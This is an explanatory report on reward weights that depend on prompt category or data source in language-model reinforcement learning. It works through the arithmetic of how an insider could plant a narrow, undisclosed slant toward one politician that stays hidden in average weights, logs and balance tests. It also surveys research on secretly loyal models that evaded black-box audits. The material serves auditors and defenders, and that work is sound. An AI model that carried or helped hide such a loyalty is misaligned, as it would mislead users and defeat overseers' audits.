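# Reward weights that depend on prompt category or data source, and how an insider could misuse them

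## How reward weights and routing work, and who can change them

A large language model begins as a neural network that predicts text. The company that builds it then turns it into an assistant through post-training, which usually ends with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each answer a rating called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely.

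A reward often combines several scores, such as helpfulness, accuracy, and even-handedness on contested questions, and the developer decides how much each counts. Developers may also weight the scores differently depending on the prompt, for example for a mathematics problem and a question about a senator. This is ordinary engineering, but it also gives someone inside the company a way to change the model's priorities on a few subjects, such as one politician or the company itself, without changing how other prompts are treated.

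### One training step

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, a post about an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, briefly describes the training procedure. OpenAI takes a pre-trained model, trains it on a broad set of good responses written by people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources. The company says the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's resulting behaviour.

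A single step of reinforcement learning runs as follows. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset. The model writes one or more responses, choosing each next word at random according to its own probabilities, so that two responses to the same prompt differ. Several scorers, the reward components, each give every response a number. The program multiplies each number by that component's reward weight and adds the results:

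R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, each r is a component's score, and each w is its weight. The program then changes the model's parameters slightly, making responses with high totals more likely and the others less likely. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

In an invented example, a user asks for an assessment of a senator's record, and the reward counts only helpfulness and even-handedness. Response A is lively and one-sided, and scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for even-handedness. Response B is duller and fairer, and scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on even-handedness, A totals 0.65 and B totals 0.69, so training favours B. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same scores give A 0.75 and B 0.63, so training favours A. If the two weights sum to one, training favours A whenever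 the weight on even-handedness is below 0.25.

One kind of scorer is a reward model, a separate neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. Only the difference between two scores therefore has meaning, and the size of a typical difference depends on how the reward model's training went.

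A judge is a general-purpose language model that scores responses by written instructions, such as "give a low score if the response presents only one side". Adding a sentence to the instructions that applies only to certain prompts can have the same effect as changing a reward weight, and an auditor who checks only the weights will miss it.

Rule-based checkers are ordinary programs that typically return 0 or 1. They compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or check whether a response kept to a length limit.

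Most set-ups limit how far training moves the model by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is proportional to log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, so it lowers the reward for responses that the frozen copy would almost never have written. The penalty's coefficient, usually written β, can be changed like any other setting. A lower β for some prompts lets the model drift further from its earlier behaviour on them.

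Group-relative training, or GRPO, turns the totals into an update. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each total and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. With that division, in a group made up only of A and B, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1 whatever the gap between them, so B's narrow win under the original weights affects the update as strongly as A's wider win under the altered ones. Because the program compares only responses to the same prompt, only the weights used for questions about the senator determine which answers to those questions it reinforces.

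### Weights that depend on the prompt

The weights in the formula can vary from prompt to prompt. Conditional weighting is any scheme in which the weights, or the choice of scorer, depend on the prompt or its source. The routing rule is the code, classifier or table that determines which weights or scorer apply. A route is one outcome of that rule, together with the prompts assigned to it. Developers have good reasons to use conditional weighting. A program that checks arithmetic is no use for scoring a poem, and caution should probably count for more in a question about medication doses than in a request for a packing list.

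Some rules set the reward weights according to the prompt's topic. Staff tag each prompt in advance with a category such as "coding" or "politics", or a classifier, which can be as crude as a keyword list, assigns the tag during training. If the classifier picks the wrong category, the reward is calculated with the wrong weights.

Other rules use the source label, the metadata field that names the dataset a prompt came from, and ignore the prompt's text. A table matches each label to a scorer or a set of weights. This is simple and reliable, but a person can change which scorer or weights apply to a prompt by moving it to another dataset or editing its label. Neither requires a change to the reward code, so a reviewer who watches only that code won't notice.

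A learned gate is harder to inspect. It is a small network inside a reward model that uses the prompt to set the weights for several internal scores. The developer trains it from data, so no file lists which weights apply to which topics. An auditor has to feed the gate prompts and record the weights that come out.

### Who can change the rules

The division of labour differs between companies, but the places where a rule can change are much the same.

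| What someone edits | What it controls | Staff who usually have access |
|---|---|---|
| Reward configuration and routing code | Weights, choice of scorer, β | Post-training researchers and engineers |
| Judge instructions | What counts as a good response | The same staff, and those who write behaviour policies |
| Category tags, keyword lists, classifiers | Which prompts enter a route | Data and classifier teams |
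| Source labels and dataset membership | Which prompts enter a route | Data engineers and curators |
| Training data for a reward model or gate | Scores and learned weights | The reward-model team and managers of human raters |

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, worry about both junior staff and executives. Junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines, data curation and model weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might catch them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, ranks company leaders and technical leads among the top concerns, along with states that have recruited an insider. Both works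 discuss access to training in general, but their argument extends easily to reward settings, which are part of the same pipeline.

The people with access no longer write most of the changes themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), states that Anthropic's own model wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of November 2026. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also help to supply the reward signal in post-training. Humans review little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. An edit to a routing rule may therefore carry an agent's name, and an investigator needs to know who instructed the agent. The LessWrong essay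 suggests that this could help defenders, because a person who directs an agent to tamper with training has to tell it so in fairly plain language, and the company can monitor those messages.

The number of changes in an update adds to the difficulty. OpenAI explains in its post on sycophancy that an update often combines many minor adjustments to the training process, which staff test separately before merging them into one model. A small change to one route would be one of many such adjustments.

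Insiders' motives are hard to document. Banerjee and Aarne list recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, ideology and personal grievance, and for executives the chance to shape policy and public debate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers an extreme case in which AI systems pass hidden loyalties on to their successors until disloyal systems are working in institutions such as the military. Most of these aims do not require a model slanted on every subject. The LessWrong essay describes a model that stays helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but nudges users towards North Korea's framing when the conversation turns to the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. An insider with a stake in one subject gains nothing from changing the model's other answers, and routine tests would be more likely to detect a broad change.

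### How threat assessments rank the danger

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, the least concerning form of subversion, because evaluators can uncover it by prompting the model repeatedly on political topics. They worry more about backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a trigger phrase or some other cue appears and so can pass tests that lack the cue. They worry most about what they call sophisticated secret loyalties, where a model schemes for the attacker on its own initiative across many situations, which they think current models cannot yet do. They consider nation-states the most likely attackers and rate insiders "moderately likely", reasoning that the law deters insiders but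 their access and detailed knowledge of the systems make success more feasible.

The report's argument about bias is sound for bias that is consistent across political topics, but its low ranking of political bias is not reassurance about narrower bias, such as a slant that covers one politician. A general test of political balance might contain two questions about that person or none, and even a strong effect on two questions barely moves an average (the next section gives the arithmetic). Such a slant falls somewhere between the report's categories of bias and backdoors. Like a backdoor, it appears only in certain contexts, but its trigger is an ordinary subject that any member of the public might raise, and an auditor who thinks to ask about the right name can find it without guessing a password.

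The report also names poisoned training data as the main route for an attack, and much of its advice on defence follows from that. An attacker can instead change a reward rule and leave the prompts and responses ordinary. Document filters and audits that examine only the data would miss this.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, Kwon, Lamerton, Draganov and colleagues (2026) argue that technical researchers should give priority to secret loyalties. They define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, when operators, auditors and users do not know of the loyalty. They offer two pieces of evidence that the problem is current. First, researchers have already trained secret loyalties into openly available models,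 and those loyalties evaded black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question the model. Second, a deployed frontier model was found to consult one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive queries. This report discusses that episode later, with the other deployed cases.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) supports the first claim with models at three scales. Detection rates stayed low even after auditors learned the principal's identity. Monitoring the training data reliably found the poisoned samples, but this is little reassurance about reward rules, for the reason just given.

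The two assessments disagree less than their rankings suggest, because they define "secret loyalty" differently. Banerjee and Aarne reserve their top category for models that plan and adapt on an attacker's behalf. Kwon and colleagues require only that the outputs favour someone and that the people affected do not know, so an undisclosed slant towards one politician qualifies even if the model does not scheme. The wider definition fits reward weights better, because changing a weight most directly produces a habit on certain prompts. Whether that habit would grow into a general aim of helping the politician is an open question. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an online essay, draws the same distinction between a behaviour the attacker specifies and a goal the model pursues by its own judgement. According to the essay, the goal would probably need substantially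 more training data. The essay also lists the reinforcement learning processes that shape later models among the few chokepoints defenders should monitor.

Kwon and colleagues call the threat addressable because a loyalty must be to someone or something, which gives defenders a target to look for. The LessWrong essay gives one writer's estimate of about 25 high-priority principals, plus 500 to 2,000 more if every technical insider with access to training is included. The estimate covers loyalty to people and organisations, but an insider might care about a policy or a dispute instead, and there are many more of those.

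### Authorised design and tampering

Suppose an auditor finds a line of code that sends prompts naming a particular senator to a separate route, where even-handedness has a different weight. The policy team may have requested the line as a safeguard before an election, after users complained of unfair answers, or an insider may have added it to favour the senator. The code can be identical in both cases. Even the direction of the weight change does not show which explanation is right, since a lower weight on one component may compensate for a stricter judge elsewhere in the reward.

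The two differ in authorisation and disclosure. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so either kind violates it. An engineer who changes a weight without approval has broken the rules even if the change log shows it. The reverse case is more troubling. A chief executive who orders gentler answers about the company has arguably authorised the change, but if the order is hidden from reviewers and users, it is secret and serves a particular actor. Kwon and colleagues would count that as a secret loyalty. They contrast it with an overt one, such as a directive that the developer documents in its model spec, which sets out intended behaviour. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with overt loyalties, because people can read the directive and object.

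A workable test for disclosure is whether the people responsible for reviewing the model, including any outside auditors, can see the rule, its stated purpose, and who approved it. This doesn't require developers to publish every weight. They treat much of their training recipe as a trade secret, and if every unpublished weight counted as tampering, the whole industry would be guilty of it. The code alone rarely shows why a rule exists or who approved it, so auditors also need the approval records.

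No insider is publicly known to have tampered with a model by changing a conditional reward rule. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders seldom see reward configurations and a company that found such a change would have reasons to keep quiet about it.

A legitimate conditional reward has, however, caused a documented accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' fondness for goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal happened to favour metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. The habit also spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. Nobody intended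 this, and it was easy to spot because the vocabulary was so odd. A slightly warmer tone towards one senator would be harder to notice. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal. Its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often, although it never shipped with the personality.

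## Why a narrow change disappears in average weights

Anyone who used ChatGPT could notice the goblins, but reward settings are harder to read, especially when averaged. A change confined to a few prompts barely moves any component's average weight, even if it reverses which answers training favours on those prompts. The numbers below are illustrative unless attributed to a named work.

### The conditional reward and the aggregate weight

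When the weights depend on the route, the total reward for response y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(c(x)) · rₖ(x, y)

Here c(x) is the route of prompt x, and wₖ(c(x)) is that route's weight for component k. If every route has the same weights, this is the ordinary weighted sum from the previous section.

The aggregate weight of component k is its average over all training prompts:

Wₖ = Σ_c p_c · wₖ(c)

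Here p_c is route c's share of the prompts, and the shares add up to one.

Many sets of route weights give the same average. Suppose two routes each take half the prompts and the average weight on even-handedness is 0.2. Both routes might use 0.2, or one might use 0.3 and the other 0.1, or one might use 0.4 and the other 0. With ten routes and three components, there are thirty weights but only three averages, so the averages don't determine the weights.

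Changes to small routes are the hardest to see in an average. A route that takes a share p of prompts can move an average weight by at most p times the change in its own weight. If the route takes 0.4% of prompts, cutting one of its weights from 1 to 0 lowers the average by only 0.004.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer normally weights helpfulness at 0.5, accuracy at 0.3 and even-handedness at 0.2. Someone then adds a route for questions about one senator, which make up 0.4% of training prompts. That route lowers the weight on even-handedness to 0 and raises the weight on helpfulness to 0.7.

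| Component | Normal weight | Weight on the senator route | Aggregate weight after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.996 × 0.5 + 0.004 × 0.7 = 0.5008 |
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Even-handedness | 0.2 | 0 | 0.996 × 0.2 + 0.004 × 0 = 0.1992 |

Rounded to two decimal places, the aggregate weights are the same as before.

A question about the senator gets two responses, one balanced and one slanted. The balanced response scores 0.70 for helpfulness, 0.80 for accuracy and 0.90 for even-handedness. The slanted response is a little livelier and much less fair, and scores 0.80, 0.80 and 0.30.

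| | Balanced response | Slanted response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weights | 0.35 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.77 | 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.70 |
| Senator route | 0.49 + 0.24 + 0 = 0.73 | 0.56 + 0.24 + 0 = 0.80 |

The balanced response scores 0.07 higher than the other response under the normal weights, but 0.07 lower on the senator route. An auditor who rescored both with the aggregate weights would get 0.770 for the balanced response and 0.700 for the other, and would wrongly conclude that training favours the balanced one.

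Knowing the size of the special route doesn't help much either. An auditor might learn that the average weight on even-handedness is 0.1992 and that 0.4% of prompts go to a separate route. The weight on that route could be 0, with 0.2 everywhere else, or it could be 1, with about 0.196 everywhere else, so the auditor needs the weights for each route.

The preference also reverses well before the weight on even-handedness reaches zero. If the weight removed from even-handedness is added to helpfulness, the two responses tie when even-handedness has a weight of 0.1, and the slanted response wins at any lower weight. At 0.09, the slanted response scores 0.755 and the other scores 0.748. A search for weights of exactly zero would miss this case.

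The example depends on the slanted response scoring higher for helpfulness. If both responses scored 0.80, removing even-handedness would leave them tied, and training would favor neither. Setting the weight to zero removes the penalty for one-sided responses whether they favor or oppose the senator, so the remaining components determine which slant scores higher, if either does. An auditor should therefore score responses slanted in each direction before guessing what a rule was for.

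### Averages in logs and tests

The change is hard to see in training logs for the same reason. A developer usually watches the mean reward over all prompts. If the model still gives balanced answers about the senator, the new rule lowers the reward on those prompts from 0.77 to 0.73, and the overall mean falls by 0.00016. If the model later switches to slanted answers, the reward on those prompts rises to 0.80, and the overall mean ends up 0.00012 above its original value. Neither shift would be visible among the normal fluctuations of a training run.

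Tests of the finished model have a similar weakness. A test of political balance might have 500 questions, two of them about the senator. If the even-handedness score on those two falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the average over the whole test falls by 2 × 0.60 / 500, or 0.0024. If scores on individual questions typically vary by 0.2, the standard error of the average is about 0.009, nearly four times as large as that drop. The test might also contain no questions about the senator. If the developer draws 500 questions at random from a pool in which 0.4% concern the senator, the chance of drawing none of those is 13%, and with 100 questions it is 67%.

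Adding more questions of the same general kind would improve detection only slowly. Fifty questions about the senator would reveal a drop of 0.60 at once, but someone has to think to ask them. Detection is easier inside the company because an auditor can split the logs by route and, with the logged scores, estimate each route's weights, as a later section explains.

### What group-relative training does with a small gap

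A gap of 0.07 looks too small to matter much, but the division by the group's standard deviation turns it into a full-strength signal. The number that comes out for each response is its advantage:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

On the senator route, each total is 0.035 from the mean and the standard deviation is also 0.035, so the slanted response gets +1 and the balanced one gets −1. These signs are reversed under the normal weights, so the senator route produces an equally strong update in the opposite direction.

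Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) work through the same effect in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, using two responses that each get two scores of 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. The advantages are ±0.7071 instead of ±1 because they use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. They treat the effect as a defect, since a response that satisfies both criteria should get a stronger push than one that satisfies only one.

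Groups of two are small but plausible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes research in which training with two responses per prompt matched or beat training with sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks. Larger groups behave similarly. With the totals from the example, if one response out of eight is slanted and the rest are balanced, the slanted one gets +2.65 and each balanced one gets −0.38. These figures stay the same if the gap shrinks from 0.07 to 0.007. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the amplification stops only when the gap is about as small as that constant.

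Each group holds responses to a single prompt, so the 99.6% of prompts with normal weights do not correct the ranking of responses to the other 0.4%. *CorrGRPO* (2026) distinguishes the formula's numerator, which applies the relative reward weights and determines the order of the responses, from its denominator, which sets the scale of the update based on the spread of the scores and how they vary together.

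Other ways of normalising rewards change the strength of the signal. Some programs only subtract the group's mean. Others divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch (all the responses in one training step). If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.2, the slanted response gets 0.035 / 0.2 = 0.175, which is less than a fifth of what it gets from group normalisation but still more than the balanced response gets.

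A program can also subtract the mean reward of the whole batch instead of the group's, which brings rewards from other routes into the comparison. If the batch mean is 0.6, the balanced response about the senator (0.65) and the slanted one (1.0) are both above average, so training pushes both up. This makes single updates noisier, but training still favours the same response over many samples, because subtracting the same number from every reward cancels out on average.

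A third choice is to normalise within each dataset. Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026) do this in *ReCal* to train a model that picks which other language model should answer a question. Reward sizes and spreads differ between datasets, and they wanted to stop some datasets from dominating the updates. If the questions about the senator have their own source label, and their responses differ as in the example, normalising by dataset brings the advantages back to ±1. This matters for audits because changing a source label can change the strength of training even if the new label has the same reward weights as the old one.

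| How the program normalises | Slanted response, normal weights | Slanted response, senator route |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the group mean only | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| Also divides by the group's standard deviation | −1 | +1 |
| Divides by a batch standard deviation of 0.2 instead | −0.175 | +0.175 |
| Divides by the standard deviation of a separate dataset of such pairs | −1 | +1 |

Developers have ordinary reasons to keep the group division. When Liu and colleagues removed it while training a small model to use software tools, the model never learned the required output format. Its format score was 0%, compared with 76% with the division.

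*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report from Alibaba on a model that plans tasks on mobile phones, describes a compromise. Its developers wanted to reward efficiency only slightly. They found that when every attempt at a task succeeded, the attempts differed only in efficiency, and the division cancelled efficiency's small coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.1 gave advantages about the same size as a much larger one would have. They therefore set a minimum value for the denominator, but only when most attempts succeed. With a minimum of 0.4, the advantages in the senator example would shrink from ±1 to about ±0.09.

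The same cancellation makes a weight of zero very different from a weight of 0.01. If two responses tie on everything except even-handedness, a weight of 0.01 still gives the more even-handed one +1 and the other −1, while a weight of zero gives both the same score.

### Effective weight

A component's influence, called its effective weight, depends on both its weight in the configuration file and how much its scores differ between responses to the same prompt. An auditor therefore can't judge it from the file alone. In the example, helpfulness has a normal weight of 0.5, but the two responses differ on it by only 0.10, so it contributes 0.05 to the gap. Even-handedness has a weight of 0.2 and a difference of 0.60, so it contributes 0.12, more than twice as much. Accuracy has a weight of 0.3 but no influence on this pair, because the responses tie on it.

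Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a formula for it. In very large groups, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the component after weighting, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. If the components vary independently, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is simply σᵢ/σ. For two independent components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first.

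The formula also applies to a more realistic version of the senator example, in which responses differ in accuracy too. If half of a large group is slanted, the gap of 0.07 produces a standard deviation of 0.035. If accuracy varies independently with a weighted standard deviation of 0.06, the correlation between slant and advantage falls from 1 to about 0.5. Accuracy now decides many individual comparisons. Over many prompts, though, differences in accuracy favour slanted and balanced responses equally often, while the weight change always favours slanted ones.

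Ichihara and colleagues saw a reward component with widely varying scores dominate training. They trained several models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary group-relative training raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese by answering in English, which earned it 0.99 for readability. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a greater imbalance, in which one of two rewards dominated the updates roughly tenfold because it was on a larger numerical scale.

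MO-GRPO and GDPO try to solve this by normalising each reward component separately within the group before adding them up. GDPO applies the reward weights after normalising, then rescales the results over the whole batch. Components that vary at all then contribute on a comparable scale, so the written weights should better reflect each component's actual influence.

In the senator example, however, normalising each component separately reverses the result under the normal weights. The slanted response gets +1 for helpfulness, 0 for accuracy and −1 for even-handedness. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and before any rescaling over the batch, it totals +0.3 and the balanced response totals −0.3. The slanted response now wins without any tampering, because the method treats a 0.10 difference in helpfulness as equal to a 0.60 difference in even-handedness. On the senator route its lead grows,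 to +0.7 against −0.7. The Qwen-Planner-Agent developers object to separate normalisation because it changes the components' effective weights and can change which response ranks higher. An auditor can't tell which behaviour a set of weights favours without checking the normalisation.

Reward weights can also matter less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. With both training methods they used, this changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The share rose clearly only when the weight on length reached 0.25. They argue that the model kept its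 answers short at almost any weight because this was much easier to learn than solving the problems.

Changing the conditions of a reward had a much larger effect. When the model could earn the length reward only for a correct answer, the share of overlong AIME answers under ordinary group-relative training rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, though the length weight was still 1. An auditor who compared only the two runs' weights would have found no difference.

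Routine engineering can change effective weights too. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that transcribes document pages and learns from 34 reward terms. In one run, the term for text formatting became the largest influence on the ranking within ten steps, while the influence of the term for tables fell by half and the table scores got worse. In another case, the team moved the term for formulas into its own group. Because the program scaled the group weights to add up to one, this apparently neutral change cut the term's effective weight by a factor of four.

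The same team's program also adjusts weights during training. If responses stop differing on a group of terms, that group can lose up to 70% of its weight, unless staff exempt it. The starting weights may therefore differ from the ones that shaped the model, and auditors should also check whether any group was exempted. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls reward weights "an unreliable interface for controlling trade-offs".

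The average also depends on which prompts it includes. Even-handedness scores probably hardly differ between two solutions to an algebra problem, so the component's weight there has no effect. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that with GDPO, under idealised conditions, a reward's share of the training signal in a batch is proportional to the share of groups in which its scores differ. Suppose that even-handedness scores differ on 5% of prompts, including all those about the senator. The senator route then accounts for 8% of those prompts. The component's average weight over them falls from 0.2 to 0.184, a drop of 8% instead of 0.4%. An auditor could still overlook that drop, but it is visible at two decimal places.

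### What limits the effect

Reversing a preference on a few prompts might not change the model if those prompts come up too rarely during training. If each step uses 512 prompts, a route with 0.4% of them gets about 2 per step and 2,048 in 1,000 steps. About 13% of steps contain none. The prompts may also repeat. Liu and colleagues trained on 40,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps of 512. With the same number of prompts and steps, the senator route would hold 160 distinct questions, and the model would see each one six or seven times. Whether that is enough depends on the model, the learning rate and how much the new behavior differs from the old.

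The model also has to write slanted responses before training can reinforce them. If 10% of its responses are slanted and it writes eight per prompt, about 1,170 of the 2,048 prompts (57%) get at least one slanted response. If 1% are slanted, only about 160 prompts (8%) do. The other prompts still produce updates, but those updates come from other differences between the responses.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for rewards of 0 or 1, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G when k of G responses are correct. It is zero if all the responses agree and largest if they split evenly. Using published success rates for about 216,000 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would agree completely and produce no update. The formula also applies to a group with any two reward levels, such as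 0.73 and 0.80, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. The push towards slant is therefore weak when slanted answers are rare and grows as they become more common, up to an even split, so a slow start in the logs doesn't rule out a larger effect later.

The KL penalty holds the model back as well. If training ran to completion on the raw rewards, the probability of each response would be proportional to

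π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the frozen copy of the model and β is the penalty's coefficient. Liang and colleagues use a version of this standard result. The ideal behaviour on a prompt depends only on the frozen model, the rewards for that prompt and β, so weights on other routes drop out here too. Suppose the frozen model gives slanted answers about the senator 10% of the time and balanced ones otherwise. With β at 0.1, the changed weights raise the slanted share to 18%, and the normal weights would have lowered it to 5%. With β at 0.01, the changed weights raise it to over 99%.

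These figures probably understate the effect of group-relative training at a given β. In the formulation that Ichihara and colleagues use, the program normalises the rewards and then applies the penalty separately, so the small gap is amplified before the penalty is applied. However, the formula describes the end state of training, and a route that gets two prompts per step may never come close to it.

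The last limit comes from the model's shared parameters. If even-handedness matters on 5% of prompts, each step contains about 24 prompts that reward it under the normal weights and 2 from the senator route that don't. The group calculation keeps the two sets apart, but both update the same network. If the model learns one general habit of fairness, the 24 prompts may make its answers about the senator fairer too. If it learns to treat the senator's name as a special case, the two kinds of update interfere much less.

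Spill-over can also run the other way, spreading the slant to questions about the senator's party or opponents, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. That would weaken the insider's control and give auditors more places to find the change. We can't calculate from the reward how far a habit will spread, but later sections describe experiments that measured it.

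## Where conditional rewards appear in published training pipelines

The senator route was an invented example, but developers have published real rules of the same form since at least 2023. Most exist to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, or to score tasks that have little in common. Conditional rewards are therefore ordinary, and it helps an auditor to know what the usual ones do and what records they leave.

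### Llama 2's choice between two scores

Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2, its 2023 language model, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each response received only one of the two scores. With S for the safety score and H for the helpfulness score, the rule was

R(x, y) = S(x, y) if prompt x has a safety tag or S(x, y) < 0.15

R(x, y) = H(x, y) otherwise

Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. On those prompts helpfulness had a weight of zero.

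Although the tag is attached to the prompt, the threshold applies to each response, so two responses to the same untagged prompt can get their rewards from different models. If both score 0.90 for helpfulness, but one scores 0.14 for safety and the other 0.16, the first gets a reward of 0.14 and the second gets 0.90. An auditor who sorts the training prompts by route will miss this, because the route for an untagged prompt depends on what the model writes.

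Meta used two reward models because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one model to judge both. Its test results support this. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with the human choice 63.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. The safety model had a smaller lead on safety comparisons, 64.5% to 62.8%.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it (recall). The other 45% would have received the helpfulness score on an untagged prompt, so their reward depended on whether the prompt was tagged. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.30 and a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets 0.30 on a tagged prompt, and 0.90 if someone removes the tag.

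To check a rule like this, an auditor needs the tags in the prompt dataset, the threshold in the reward code, and the version of the safety model. The version matters because Meta kept retraining its reward models as new human ratings arrived, and a retrained model can move a response's score across the 0.15 threshold even if nobody changes the threshold.

### Beam's separate scorers

Newer pipelines switch between many more scorers. The AI company Reflection describes one such pipeline in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a large model whose parameters anyone can download. Reflection first trained two intermediate models, an "agentic teacher" for coding and similar work and an "alignment teacher" for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. It then trained Beam to combine what the two had learned. The alignment teacher trained on a mix of several task sets, each with its own way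 of calculating the reward.

For the safety tasks, a judge decides whether the model answered the request, refused it, or pivoted to something else. Each prompt is labeled harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, refusing or pivoting passes and answering fails. If the label is harmless, the results are reversed, so changing a prompt's label flips the reward for the same response.

The judge also gets different information depending on the category of task:

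| Task category | What the judge sees besides the response |
|---|---|
| Single request | The request |
| Conversation | The request and the earlier turns |
| Jailbreak (a request disguised to get past refusals) | The request and the intent behind the disguise |
| Task with software tools | The earlier turns and the unsafe action |

Reflection explains that showing the judge the intent makes it more accurate when an attacker has encoded a request or buried it among innocent questions. But the judge then depends on someone having recorded the intent correctly. If the record describes a harmful request as harmless curiosity, the judge starts with false information. An auditor would want the category, the harmful or harmless label, the recorded intent and the judge's instructions for every prompt. The first three are stored with the data, outside the reward code.

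The safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the alignment teacher's training mixture, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. Harmless safety tasks were therefore about 0.8% of the mixture. A route isn't suspicious merely because it receives less than 1% of prompts.

During reinforcement learning, the alignment teacher's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to its starting point, and its willingness to answer harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The safety tasks probably caused much of this despite their small share of the mixture, especially since they lean heavily towards harmful requests, but Reflection trained on the whole mixture at once and did not isolate their effect. When it combined the two teachers, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The reward rule therefore affects the released model only indirectly, and an auditor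 should test both that model and the alignment teacher.

Another set of tasks, about 3% of the mixture, teaches the model to admit when it doesn't know a fact. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p on average, so answering is better than declining only when p is above 0.5. In open conversation, this reward would teach the model to dodge questions. Reflection instead penalises responses there that withhold an answer without good reason. Both rules are sensible, and the reward for "I don't know" therefore depends on the type of task.

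Reflection also trained the model on questions about its own identity. A judge rewarded it for keeping to its default persona as a helpful AI assistant made by Reflection, even when users tried to talk it out of that persona. Special reward rules for questions about the developer's own product are therefore normal too. Whether they are harmless depends on the judge's instructions, where changing a single sentence could be enough to reward praise of the company instead of a correct statement of who built the model.

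Weights may not be the right thing for an auditor to look for, as the rewards for helpfulness show. A judge scores the model's response from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a fixed response from another model. The program multiplies that score by factors from two other graders, one for padding and one for withheld content, then subtracts a length penalty. An auditor who expects a weighted sum would find no weight for either grader in the usual place.

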